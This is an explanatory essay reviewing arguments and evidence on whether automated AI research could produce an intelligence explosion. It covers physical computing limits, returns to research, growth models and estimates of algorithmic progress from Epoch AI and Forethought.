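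A much higher limit applies to any machine. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated how fast a computer of a given mass could run. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a system to change from one distinguishable state to another, and this time is shorter for systems with more energy. A computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't raise the total, because each one then runs more slowly. Lloyd used E = mc² to find all the energy in a kilogram of matter, and got a limit of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

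One Rubin chip performs 3.5 × 10¹⁶ four-bit operations per second. Even if each of these counts as 3,000 elementary operations and the chip weighs a kilogram, Lloyd's limit is about 5 × 10³⁰ times higher, or 102 doublings away. At one doubling every two years, the pace Lloyd gave for Moore's law, that would take two centuries. Real computers are so far below the limit because almost all their energy is held in the mass of their parts, and because they use billions of electrons to store one bit. Engineers have no way to use the energy in the mass, so this limit has little bearing on the first years after full automation.

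### Felten's chess argument

The number of operations a computer can perform doesn't show how much ability they produce. In a 2018 post for Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, the computer scientist Edward Felten argued that each equal gain in ability from self-improvement might take twice as much computing power as the one before. If so, even an enormous stock of computers would add rather little ability.

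Felten used the example of chess, where the Elo rating measures a player's strength and a player with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time. Over more than thirty years, the best programs' ratings rose in almost a straight line, while computing power and the performance of the algorithms both grew exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, each doubling of a machine's intelligence adds the same amount to its skill as a designer. Felten assumed that intelligence then grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. After time T, it would reach roughly T log T, which is barely faster than linear growth. Felten found it very plausible that machine design has returns like these, but accepted that nobody could be sure.

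The line is straight partly because of the choice of scale. A 100-point lead gives a 64% chance of winning, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who doubts that an explosion is inevitable, makes the same point about scales as Chalmers.

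Chess also differs from research in that a chess program can use extra computing power only to choose one player's moves, whereas a company can use it to run more automated researchers. The number of researchers grows in proportion to efficiency, not to its logarithm, although duplicated work offsets part of the gain.

The most important assumption in Felten's equation is that a designer of a given skill adds a fixed amount to intelligence each year. Improvements to chips and algorithms have usually worked as percentages, cutting costs by some fraction whatever the starting level. If design skill still rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, A, but each improvement multiplies A by some factor, then A grows at a rate proportional to A log A. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this produces doubly exponential growth, in which the number of digits in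 A grows exponentially, though A never becomes infinite. But if each doubling also takes even 10% more work than the last, growth eventually drops below exponential and there is no explosion, as Felten concluded. The argument therefore depends on how quickly research gets harder, and chess ratings are poor evidence about that.

Felten called this a question for computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Walsh also raised complexity as an obstacle, according to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018). For some problems, every known method takes exponentially more work as the problem grows, and a more intelligent system can't beat a proven bound. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, replies that such bounds often describe the worst case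 and that approximate answers can take far less work. It notes that brute-force search fails even in chess, where the gains came from searching more cleverly.

Many supposed bounds are also unproven. Genewein and colleagues mention that in 2026 AI systems produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that the time needed to solve certain logic problems grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

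### What would explode?

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, pointed to a more basic difficulty in equating faster computing with greater intelligence. If faster computers sped up an entire virtual world, its inhabitants would notice nothing, because their clocks would speed up too. People outside would see everything accelerate until they could no longer follow it, but it is hard to say that this would be an explosion of intelligence as well as of computing power. Speeding up only the thinkers would give them more time to reflect on each observation, which should improve their decisions. But they would also receive fewer observations per hour of thought, and there may be a limit to what anyone can work out from a small amount of information.

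Intelligence may also have a maximum. Noughts and crosses has a perfect strategy, and no amount of computing power can improve on it. Chess has one too, searching every line of play to the end, but this would take far too much computation. Hutter and Shane Legg extended the idea to all tasks by defining intelligence as average success across every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. The score runs from 0 to 1, so intelligence measured this way cannot grow without limit. An idealised agent called AIXI gets the highest score, but no real computer can run it, so real systems can approach that score but never reach it.

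A measure of intelligence that has an upper limit can be rescaled so that it goes to infinity. For example, if a chess program's intelligence I approaches 1, then 1/(1 − I) grows without limit. Hutter thought the original scale was more natural, but conceded that a tiny lead near the top might still decide which of two agents survives, much as fractions of a second decide races.

How far people are below the upper limit of intelligence matters more for the pace of AI progress. Like Chalmers, Hutter doubted that people are close to the limit, though he couldn't rule it out. Even a system with a perfect score in some field could still become cheaper and faster, which the score doesn't measure. Hutter thought an intelligence explosion was implausible if computing power stayed fixed, even with better algorithms, but he gave no calculation to support this. In a 2026 report, Genewein and colleagues,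 including Hutter, wrote that AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if large groups of AI systems working together are counted.

### Can a program add information to itself?

Another argument against self-improvement comes from information theory. A standard measure of the information in a program is the length of its shortest complete description. If a program designs its successor without outside input, the original program plus an instruction to run it is a complete description of the successor. By this measure, the successor contains hardly more information than the original. The same is true of the thousandth generation, whose description needs only a few more digits to specify which generation it is.

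This is correct, but information in this sense is different from ability. The rules of chess fit on a page, and they determine the best move in every position. A beginner who knows the rules lacks only the computation needed to find that move. DeepMind's AlphaZero started from the rules of chess, shogi and Go, played against itself, learned from the results and became superhuman at all three. Much of AI research is similar, because a computer can test whether a new training method works on a given set of data by running it.

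The rules of a game determine who has won, which gave AlphaZero a clear signal of success that many fields lack. Genewein and colleagues call the absence of such a signal for general intelligence the "evaluation problem", and warn that self-improvement may stall or degenerate without one. They cite evidence that performance levels off or falls when developers naively and repeatedly train models on their own output. Letting a model search for longer and then training the next one on the improved answers may avoid this, as it did for AlphaZero.

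The argument also assumes that the program is isolated, but real AI systems read new text, talk to users and can run experiments. Measuring the outside world gives them information they could not have worked out by thinking alone. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, suspects that this outside information may not be enough for systems trained mainly on human writing, because they may only be able to recombine concepts that people already have. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a model trained only on science from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity.

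If Lerchner is right, a system would have to form new concepts from raw observations and check them against the world, which can go no faster than the chemical reactions or organisms involved. This would slow progress without capping it. Research on algorithms would be affected less, since its experiments need only computers. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* that automated researchers could use such experiments to find algorithms that learn from far less data, before turning to the rest of the economy.

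### How far software could improve

For a company with a fixed stock of chips, the most important limit is how much algorithms can improve, and nobody can derive that limit from physics. Davidson and Houlden estimated it by interviewing people about possible improvements and having others review the results. They estimated that 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of improvement would remain once AI can do all of the research. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, the remaining improvement would take 6 to 16 years.

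The first part of this distance is the gap between AI systems and the human brain. *Foom & Doom 1* treats the brain as proof that much more efficient AI is possible. Hutter cites estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, so thirty years of life require between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations. The Rubin site could perform that many in eleven minutes to two hours. A three-month training run there at full speed would use roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as a person needs to grow up and become a researcher. If the run produced a system about as capable as that person, matching the brain's efficiency would reduce the computation needed by three or four orders of magnitude.

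These figures are rough, and they leave out evolution, which shaped how brains learn over hundreds of millions of years. An AI company would have to do some equivalent of evolution's search, though only once. The brain probably doesn't set the limit for hardware either. It runs on about 20 watts, so by the same estimates it performs at most 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. The limit that Ho and colleagues found for conventional chips is about nine times higher.

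The rest of the range depends on algorithms more efficient than the brain's, for which there is little evidence. Davidson explained in a comment that a reviewer had suggested further fundamental improvements, and that leaving them out would have biased the estimate downwards. Davidson also agreed that the true uncertainty is far wider than the model's range, so very dramatic explosions should get more weight than they have in the model. But a wider range also puts more weight on low ceilings.

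Part of the estimate relies on the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers derived in 2022 from experiments on language models. The law gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more training data. By this rule, a human brain is much too large for the few decades it spends learning, and the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. The total computation would be similar, since a honeybee has roughly 90,000 times fewer neurons than a human and a million years is about 33,000 times as long as thirty years.

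James Tillman, a research fellow at Forethought, said he doubts this part of the estimate in Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (November 2026). His doubt seems reasonable, because the law describes how well one family of models predicts text and may not hold for a very different kind of learner. Such a learner would also need a source for a million years of useful experience. Without this part of the estimate, the ceiling would be lower, but the gap between current systems and the brain would remain.

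### Distance and speed

A high limit allows many doublings, but the speed of progress depends on how long each one takes. Six orders of magnitude are about 20 doublings, and sixteen are about 53. In the table, the first doubling takes a month, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the same time, or 10% more. The table includes the conventional-chip limit only to illustrate the effect of a low limit, since factories couldn't produce new chips at this rate.

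| Distance to the ceiling | 10% less time for each doubling | Final pace, compared with the first month | Same time for each | 10% more time for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 doublings (conventional chips) | 6 months | 2 times | 8 months | 11 months |
| 20 doublings (software, low estimate) | 9 months | 7 times | 20 months | 5 years |
| 53 doublings (software, high estimate) | 10 months | 240 times | 4.4 years | 129 years |

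If each doubling takes longer than the last, a ceiling 53 doublings away hardly matters, because progress would become very slow long before reaching it. If each doubling takes less time, the ceiling determines the top speed. With room for 8 doublings, the acceleration ends within six months and the pace only doubles. With room for 53, the pace rises 240-fold. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* makes the same point, that higher limits also give progress more time to accelerate.

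The 240-fold figure requires the last doubling to take about three hours. Ord calls the time for one pass through the loop the "generation time", and thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring it arbitrarily close to zero. If no doubling could take less than a week, the 53 doublings would take about 17 months instead of 10. Ord also proves that, no matter how much each generation gains, growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

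Even with a minimum time per generation, growth could be fast. Suppose each generation raises capability from A to A + A². Starting from 1, capability would reach 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. At three months per generation, it would pass 10¹⁶, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, in under two years. This requires each generation to multiply capability by a larger factor than the last one did, and whether that is realistic depends on how quickly research gets harder.

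## 2017 to 2023: evidence that research gets harder as it advances

Bostrom and Felten could only guess how quickly it gets harder to design better machines. Economists have measured something close to this in other technologies, by comparing how fast a technology improves with how many people work on it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues made this comparison for a range of industries, products and firms in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020).

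They began with a relationship found in many growth models, in which a technology's growth rate equals the effective number of researchers multiplied by their research productivity. Dividing the growth rate by the effective number of researchers gives research productivity. If 1,000 researchers improve a product by 10% a year, and a decade later it takes 2,000 to achieve the same rate, research productivity has halved.

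Computer chips are the best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Ideas were also getting harder to find in every other area the paper covers.

Other researchers had found similar declines, and *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) collects some of them. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty new drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Developed countries spent over 60% more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, yet growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%. These findings gave quantitative evidence for Allen and Greaves's complexity brake, at least for human researchers.

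### How much harder is too hard?

The chip industry had to double its research effort about every ten years, which no industry can do forever. An AI company's automated workforce would instead double with each doubling of efficiency. As in Eth and Davidson's toy example, progress would then slow only if each doubling took more than twice as much research as the last.

Chips were far from that threshold. Transistor counts doubled 21 or 22 times between 1971 and 2014 while research effort grew 18-fold, so each doubling took about 14% more effort than the one before. If research effort had grown at a similar rate before 1971, the returns to research were about five, meaning that transistor counts doubled about five times for every doubling of cumulative effort.

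Thorstad cites the 18-fold fall in research productivity as evidence that self-improving AI would slow down. The figure shows that research got harder, but a workforce that grew as fast as transistor counts would easily have made up for the fall.

Other fields would fail the same test. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year, which doubles it every 35 years. If the research behind that growth had expanded as fast as chip research, each doubling would have needed about ten times as much effort as the last. So it matters a great deal whether AI software is more like chips or more like a whole economy. Researchers began to estimate this in 2024.

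Chips also show that good returns are not enough for a runaway feedback loop. In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, software engineer Steve Newman (2023) points out that engineers design chips with demanding software, which runs better on better chips, yet the industry's progress never ran out of control. He lists this among several loops that reached a limit. Unlike full automation, though, chip design still needed people, and better chips did not produce more of them.

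### The last human task

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones model research as a long list of tasks, each of which people do until a machine can take over. The tasks are complements, so doing too little of one limits how much the others contribute.

Suppose a laboratory spreads 100 researchers evenly over ten tasks, and machines then take over nine of the tasks. If all 100 people move to the tenth task, it has ten times as many people as before. The laboratory can then produce ten times as much if it has enough machines for the other nine tasks, but more machines than that would add nothing. Newman used the same multiples for AI research, treating 50% automation as roughly doubling the number of researchers and 90% as multiplying it by ten.

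In the economists' model, a single burst of automation produces a one-time gain, after which growth returns to its old rate. If machines instead take over a tenth of the remaining tasks every year, a fixed number of people can focus on fewer tasks, so each remaining task gets about 11% more people every year. Technology can then grow exponentially without any new researchers, but its growth rate doesn't keep rising.

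Explosive growth requires machines to do every task. Technology then advances according to the equation dA/dt = K × A^φ, where A is the level of technology, K is the stock of machines and φ measures how existing technology affects further discovery. K also grows, because better technology raises output, part of which goes toward more machines. If φ is above zero, technology reaches infinity in a finite time, whereas growth slows even with full automation if φ is below zero.

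Research productivity can fall when φ is between zero and one. With φ at 0.5, a fourfold rise in A doubles the amount each machine adds to technology but halves the percentage it adds, which Bloom and colleagues would record as a halving of research productivity. Growth still explodes because the number of machines rises fast enough to compensate. The chip figures correspond to a φ of about 0.8.

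Aghion and colleagues did not predict an explosion, and thought the evidence pointed to low values of φ on average. They distinguished two possible causes of a low φ. Researchers may have to learn more and more before they can contribute, a burden that a machine with a much larger memory might escape. Or they may have already found the easiest ideas, in which case AI would be better at finding ideas but would still be left with the harder ones.

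How much the last task matters also depends on how well machines can make up for a shortage of people. If they can do so moderately well (an elasticity of substitution of one, in economists' terms), growth can explode when machines do only about half the tasks in research and half in the rest of the economy. The economist Philip Trammell found an error in the published proof of this result and supplied a correct proof.

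Aghion and colleagues thought it more natural to assume that the tasks are strong complements. If machines could easily replace researchers, their model would produce explosive growth without any further automation. They noted that the fastest computers had become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth had not accelerated. This is good evidence that one rapidly improving input cannot accelerate the growth of a whole economy by itself. It is weaker evidence about AI research, which uses far fewer kinds of input and depends heavily on computing.

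Full automation leaves no human task to slow the work, but other essential inputs could still slow it. In AI research, the most likely one is compute for experiments. Aghion and colleagues gave power stations as a more general example, because the laws of thermodynamics limit their efficiency no matter how clever their designers are.

Partial automation could even discourage research. In an appendix, the economists consider innovations with two steps, where machines do the first and people have to do the second. If machines do the first step almost instantly, each new product replaces the last one so quickly that human research is no longer profitable. Companies then stop investing in it, and growth tapers off.

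### Science as a loop that already exists

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, argued in a 2017 essay that science is already an example of a self-improving system. Scientists use past discoveries to make new ones, and better tools help them build better tools. Yet he judged that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. He had argued in a 2012 essay, *The Singularity is not coming*, that scientific progress is linear even though the number of scientists grows exponentially. By the same reasoning, a self-improving AI would stagnate unless its computing power grew exponentially, and even then it might make only linear progress.

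Chollet argued that the pattern arises because improving one part of a system leaves another part as the bottleneck, and because larger systems are harder to coordinate. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* makes the related argument that adding agents and computing power to current AI brings more loss and repetition.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet's 2017 essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear but blamed human bureaucracies, an explanation that is hard to test. His appeal to the exponential growth of the world economy is more useful, since it contradicts Chollet's claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially in practice. Transistor counts also contradict that claim, since they grew exponentially for decades, though with exponentially growing effort. Whether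 physics has done the same depends on how one counts discoveries.

Even if Chollet is right about science, the comparison leaves out the growth of an automated workforce. A discovery in physics creates more physicists only slowly and indirectly, by making societies richer. The history of science is therefore better evidence about how quickly problems get harder than about what happens when solving them adds to the workforce.

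Chollet also argued that no mind can become more intelligent in isolation, because a person's abilities depend on their body, upbringing and culture. A brilliant child born 10,000 years ago would have had little knowledge to draw on. He added that exceptionally intelligent people today don't take over the world. He concluded that civilisation as a whole would build superhuman AI, and that a single AI system, like a single person, could not build something more intelligent than itself.

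Yudkowsky replied that people all have much the same brain, so the differences between them are weak evidence of what a very different mind could do. His example was AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go in three days and surpassed what generations of players had learned. Like AlphaZero, it had a clear signal of success, but it still shows that a system need not always depend on human culture.

He also cited a 1999 game in which Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, beat thousands of players who had coordinated their moves online. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that people combine their efforts poorly and that a single mind could do better. But full automation would at first rely on large numbers of AI copies working in parallel. If those copies combined their efforts as poorly as the chess players did, a million of them would add much less than a million times as much as one.

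Part of Chollet's argument still holds. An automated AI researcher also has an environment, made up mainly of the experiments it can run, and it can't learn from experiments faster than they finish. Yudkowsky partly accepted this. He guessed that researchers who thought a thousand times faster, with access to ordinary computers, might make progress only 50 times faster, which would still be a large acceleration. Davidson and Houlden later estimated, more cautiously, that 900 times the thinking would produce about eight times the software progress.

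### Effort against help

Newman accepted that AI would help with its own development but doubted that the help would keep up with the growing difficulty of research. He gave the example of a factory that spends $10 million a year on production and pays $5 million for research that makes the process 3% more efficient. The factory saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes over 16 years to pay for itself. A company with such poor returns can't finance an accelerating series of improvements.

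A slow payback keeps the loop's growth rate low, but doesn't by itself make that rate fall. Saving $300,000 a year on a $5 million investment is a 6% return, and money that keeps earning 6% grows exponentially. The factory's growth stops because it can never save more than the $10 million it spends. An AI company doesn't have this limit, because it can use an efficiency gain to run more researchers instead of only cutting costs. Its progress could still slow, but the factory example gives no reason to expect that.

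Newman's more specific arguments are about the other inputs. He guessed that full automation might in effect multiply the number of people working on AI by about 100, but there would not be enough computing power to test all their ideas. One estimate put staff at 18% of the cost of training a leading model, so replacing them would free little money for more chips. Human writing would also become less useful as training data once AI passed human level. He could imagine AI doubling the pace of progress for several years, or merely helping to maintain it. If AI became clearly better than people at research, he thought progress might or might not speed up.

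One sign he suggested watching for was AI progress that continued only because research budgets grew exponentially, which he would count as evidence against an explosion. But that sign would have been misleading for chips, because each doubling needed only 14% more effort than the last even though research budgets kept growing. Until AI does most of the research, improvements in AI add little to the research workforce, so progress will depend on growing budgets whether or not an explosion follows.

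Another of his signs, the kind of work AI does, is more informative. When he wrote, AI did little beyond routine coding and preparing some training data. By September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues could cite surveys and benchmarks suggesting that AI was increasingly useful for finding better algorithms.

Thorstad disputes a stronger claim, that AI will keep improving at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that AI might approach human intelligence, but asks why the acceleration should last so long afterwards. Rapid growth often stops. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

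Thorstad rejects Chalmers's example of Turing for a similar reason. He says the example shows only that design skill had a large effect at one early moment in computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. Bostrom suggested that engineers might quickly improve the first computer emulation of a human brain, but Thorstad thinks this shows only that the first improvements to a new technology can be rapid.

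Thorstad expects a slowdown mainly because good ideas run out no matter who is looking for them. He argues that even a slow decline in research productivity adds up to a very large one over many cycles of self-improvement. But the workforce also grows over those cycles. If each doubling of efficiency takes 10% more effort than the last, the twentieth takes about six times as much as the first. By then the same chips can run about 500,000 times as many AI researchers. Eth and Davidson concluded from the evidence on software that this growth in the workforce could overcome diminishing returns.

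His argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. A single process that is hard to improve can slow the whole loop, and nobody can make mines, factories and power stations thousands of times more efficient overnight. A company that improves only its software avoids most of these delays for a while, but it still needs computing power for experiments.

Thorstad also argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. That standard is reasonable for the claim that acceleration would last through many orders of magnitude. A few years of acceleration followed by a slowdown would be much less extraordinary, and his arguments do little to rule it out. He accepts that falling research productivity may not severely threaten research that goes only slightly beyond current knowledge.

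### Davidson's compute-centric model

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a model that included both the rising difficulty of AI research and the growing help AI gives with it. Cunningham and colleagues consider this model and the work of Aghion and colleagues foundations of the economics of recursive self-improvement.

The model's most important input is the amount of training compute needed, using 2020 algorithms, for an AI system that could do every cognitive task. Developers approach that amount by spending more, buying better chips and improving their algorithms, and the model tracks each of these separately. As AI becomes able to do more tasks, it takes over more of the research on chips and algorithms, which speeds up that research and brings the next level of automation sooner. The model also includes returns to research, so each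 improvement can be harder than the last.

Davidson used it to forecast how long AI would take to go from being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. His median in 2023 was 2.9 years, with an 80% chance of between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The forecast doesn't cover the pace of progress after full automation becomes possible, but he guessed that AI would go from human level to superintelligence in less than a year.

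Some of the model's simplifications bias it towards faster progress. It assumes that researchers whose tasks AI takes over move immediately to other useful work, although in practice only a few senior people might be able to do the remaining tasks. It also leaves out shortages of training data and decisions by companies or governments to go more slowly, either of which could slow progress.

Davidson also considered what would happen if computing power stopped growing and only software improved. He thought there was about a 65% chance that doublings in software efficiency would then come faster and faster. If they did, his median guess was that the acceleration would continue until efficiency had grown by two to three orders of magnitude, or roughly seven to ten doublings.

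His later work focused on this possibility. With Eth, he examined whether software research could sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips, and with Houlden he distinguished the initial jump from the feedback loop that follows. Their estimate was that software could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, whereas he had earlier guessed two to three. The new figure doesn't directly replace the old one, because progress would slow before it reached the ceiling, but it allows a much longer acceleration. In 2026 Davidson and other co-authors returned to the wider economy with a more general theory, in which several technologies improve one another and the resulting growth pays for more research.

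## 2024 and 2025: estimating whether software research can sustain itself

When Davidson put the chance of ever-faster software doublings on a fixed stock of chips at 65%, he was in effect guessing that the returns to research, r, are above one. The reason lies in an equation that economists use for research of many kinds. Leaving out a constant, it is

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

where A is algorithmic efficiency and L is research labour. The exponent λ allows for crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is 0.6, only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly research gets harder. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, L^λ / A^β, so with a fixed number of researchers each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β.

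After full automation on a fixed stock of chips, L is proportional to A, as in Eth and Davidson's toy example, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate rises over time if λ > β, which is the same as r = λ/β being above one. Aghion and colleagues' condition that φ > 0 is the special case where λ = 1, since their φ is 1 − β.

The ratio determines whether progress speeds up, but how much depends on the difference between the two exponents, because each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 7% less time than the last. With λ at 0.3 and β at 0.25, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes only about 3% less time.

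### People and AI systems in the same equation

The number of human researchers doesn't depend on A. If it grows at rate n, the growth rate of efficiency settles at the value g where extra labour offsets extra difficulty, so λn = βg and therefore g = r·n.

AI labour grows because the company buys more chips and because each chip runs more AI researchers. If computing power grows at a rate k, labour grows at k + g, and the balance becomes λ(k + g) = βg. When r is below one, the rate of progress settles at r·k/(1 − r), which is the sum of a series. The new chips alone would raise efficiency at a rate of r·k. That gain enlarges the workforce, which adds another r²·k, then r³·k and so on. When r is one or more, the sum has no limit and the rate of progress never settles.

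Suppose, for example, that r = 0.7 and that the human workforce would have tripled every year, which is a continuous growth rate of about 1.10 a year. Under human researchers, the growth rate of efficiency then settles at about 0.77 a year, or 2.2-fold annually. With AI researchers and computing power that triples every year, it settles at about 2.56 a year, or 13-fold annually. Progress can therefore end up much faster than under humans even though r is too low for a self-sustaining acceleration.

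Progress ends up slower only if computing power grows by less than about 39% a year. This threshold is about 93% if r is 0.4 and 12% if r is 0.9. It also depends on how fast the human workforce would otherwise have grown. If the workforce would only have doubled each year, computing power has to grow by just 23%. Epoch AI estimates that spending at the leading companies grows three- to fourfold a year, far above all of these figures, but that pace would be hard to sustain, since a budget that triples every year is 59,000 times as large after a decade. If computing power stops growing, the formula gives a long-run growth rate of zero, and progress keeps slowing.

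These thresholds cover software only. Larger training runs also make models more capable, and a company whose computing power grew by 39% a year instead of tripling would lose much of that gain. If progress is measured as algorithmic efficiency multiplied by computing power, which includes both sources of improvement, the threshold for r = 0.7 is about 75% a year.

The comparison assumes that AI fully replaces human labour, that r stays the same when it does, and that the efficiency of running models improves as fast as the efficiency of training them. It also assumes that a shortage of experimental compute never slows the researchers, which is probably its most generous assumption. It describes only the rate at which progress eventually settles. With λ at 0.6 and computing power tripling every year, the remaining gap to that rate roughly halves each year, so progress in the first few years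 could be quite different.

### What the data show

The human-era formula also lets us measure r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of the research workforce. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), who all worked at Epoch AI, called this the naive method and compared it with more careful statistical methods.

Their best data came from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers have published its progress since 2013. They converted 255 measurements of its strength into efficiency by treating about 99 Elo points as one doubling of computing power. They measured research input by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the computer network that tests proposed changes to the program. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the naive method gives an r of 2.4. A model that allowed for random variation, including a sudden improvement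 in 2020 when Stockfish adopted a neural network, gave 0.83. Its standard error was 0.15, so the true value could easily be above or below one.

The naive method was therefore wrong by a factor of about three in the field with the best data, enough to change a forecast from a slowdown to an explosion. Stockfish is also an imperfect guide to automated research. Computers run the tests, so the input is closer to experimental compute than to research labour, and a company with a fixed stock of chips could not increase that input by adding AI researchers.

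Erdil and colleagues had only a single figure for the overall pace of progress in each of four other fields. They measured the input by using a public research database to count the people who had published papers on the subject.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | r, central estimate | r, 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
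| Reinforcement learning (data needed to learn a task) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

All four central estimates are above one, but only for SAT solvers is the whole range above one. The doubling time for SAT solvers is very rough. Erdil and colleagues inferred it from a claim in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, and from the rule of thumb that hardware efficiency doubles every two years.

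One observation can't identify a model with four unknown parameters, so the results depend partly on prior assumptions. Erdil and colleagues started with a deliberately vague one, under which r had a 90% chance of lying between about 0.03 and 37. A single data point narrowed this range a great deal, but the narrower range is valid only if the equation is right, and nobody can check that with so little data.

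The estimate of r also depends on which inputs are counted. In a young field, the number of specialists grows much faster than the number of people in the wider discipline, so counting only specialists gives a lower r. Leaving out experimental compute makes r too high if growing computing power produced some of the improvement, because the calculation credits all of it to people. Efficiency is also hard to measure, since an algorithm may improve it far more in a large training run than in a small one.

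More data would not necessarily solve these problems. Erdil and colleagues estimated r at about 0.25 for the productivity of the whole American economy, using 66 yearly observations from Bloom and colleagues' work. But research effort and productivity had risen together so steadily that the 66 observations carried about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent ones would. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out, at the usual standard of significance, that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. Few people would believe that, but their reasons would have to come from other evidence.

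### From 1.4 to 1.2

Eth and Davidson relied heavily on Epoch AI's estimates when they argued in 2025 that software progress could accelerate on fixed hardware. Later that year, Davidson and Houlden used the computer vision figure, which they considered the best available, to derive an estimate for AI systems that do all of their own research. They made five adjustments to the figure, most of them educated guesses.

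The first two raise r. The 1.4 refers to training efficiency, but a company can use a doubling of training efficiency to train a more capable model instead of a cheaper one. Small machine learning experiments suggest that using it that way is worth about 1.7 doublings of the number of AI researchers, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden chose 2, which raised r to 2.8. They then allowed for improvements made after pretraining, such as fine-tuning and better prompts, which raised r to 4.

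The other three lower it. Past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year, whereas researchers in the loop would not, so r falls to 3. Bigger machines also made new easy discoveries available at each scale. To remove that effect, Davidson and Houlden used an OpenAI study that held performance on an image recognition test constant and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, not every nine. That brings r to 1.7. Finally, they expected returns to worsen as software approached its ceiling, so they subtracted another 0.5 for progress up to 2030, which leaves 1.2.

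A different judgement at any step could move r across the threshold. With every other step unchanged, r is about 1.0 if a doubling of training efficiency is worth 1.7 doublings of researchers, as in the machine learning experiments, and about 1.5 if it is worth 2.5 doublings, the figure from human productivity.

Davidson and Houlden allowed for this with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About 58% of that range is above one, which is the basis for their "probably (~60%)" for an initial acceleration. The figure reflects their uncertainty about the adjustments rather than an observed frequency.

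### Simulating the first years

The simulation starts at full automation and holds computing power constant after that. Before full automation, software doubles every three months, with improvements measured by how many more AI researchers they are worth. The simulation is run many times, each time with random values for four numbers: the size of the initial jump, the distance to the software ceiling, the penalty for having many researchers work in parallel, and r.

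Davidson and Houlden compared several methods of estimating the jump in the pace of software progress. Five AI researchers' direct estimates implied that progress would be about 10 times as fast, while their separate estimates of each source of the speed-up implied about 28 times. In another set of interviews, interviewees estimated that a researcher with a tenth of the computing power would slow down by about 40%, which implied a 21-fold jump. A simple economic model gave a 15-fold jump. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of 8 is lower than all of these, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made some of the easier improvements.

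Each doubling of software then takes slightly more or less time than the last, depending on r, which falls in equal steps until it reaches zero at the ceiling. The results are in years of overall AI progress at the 2020 to 2024 rate, counting both chips and software. The simulation gave a 57% chance of at least three years' progress within one year, and an 18% chance of at least ten. The chances of the same gains within four months were 41% and 12%. Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, or from that ChatGPT to o3.

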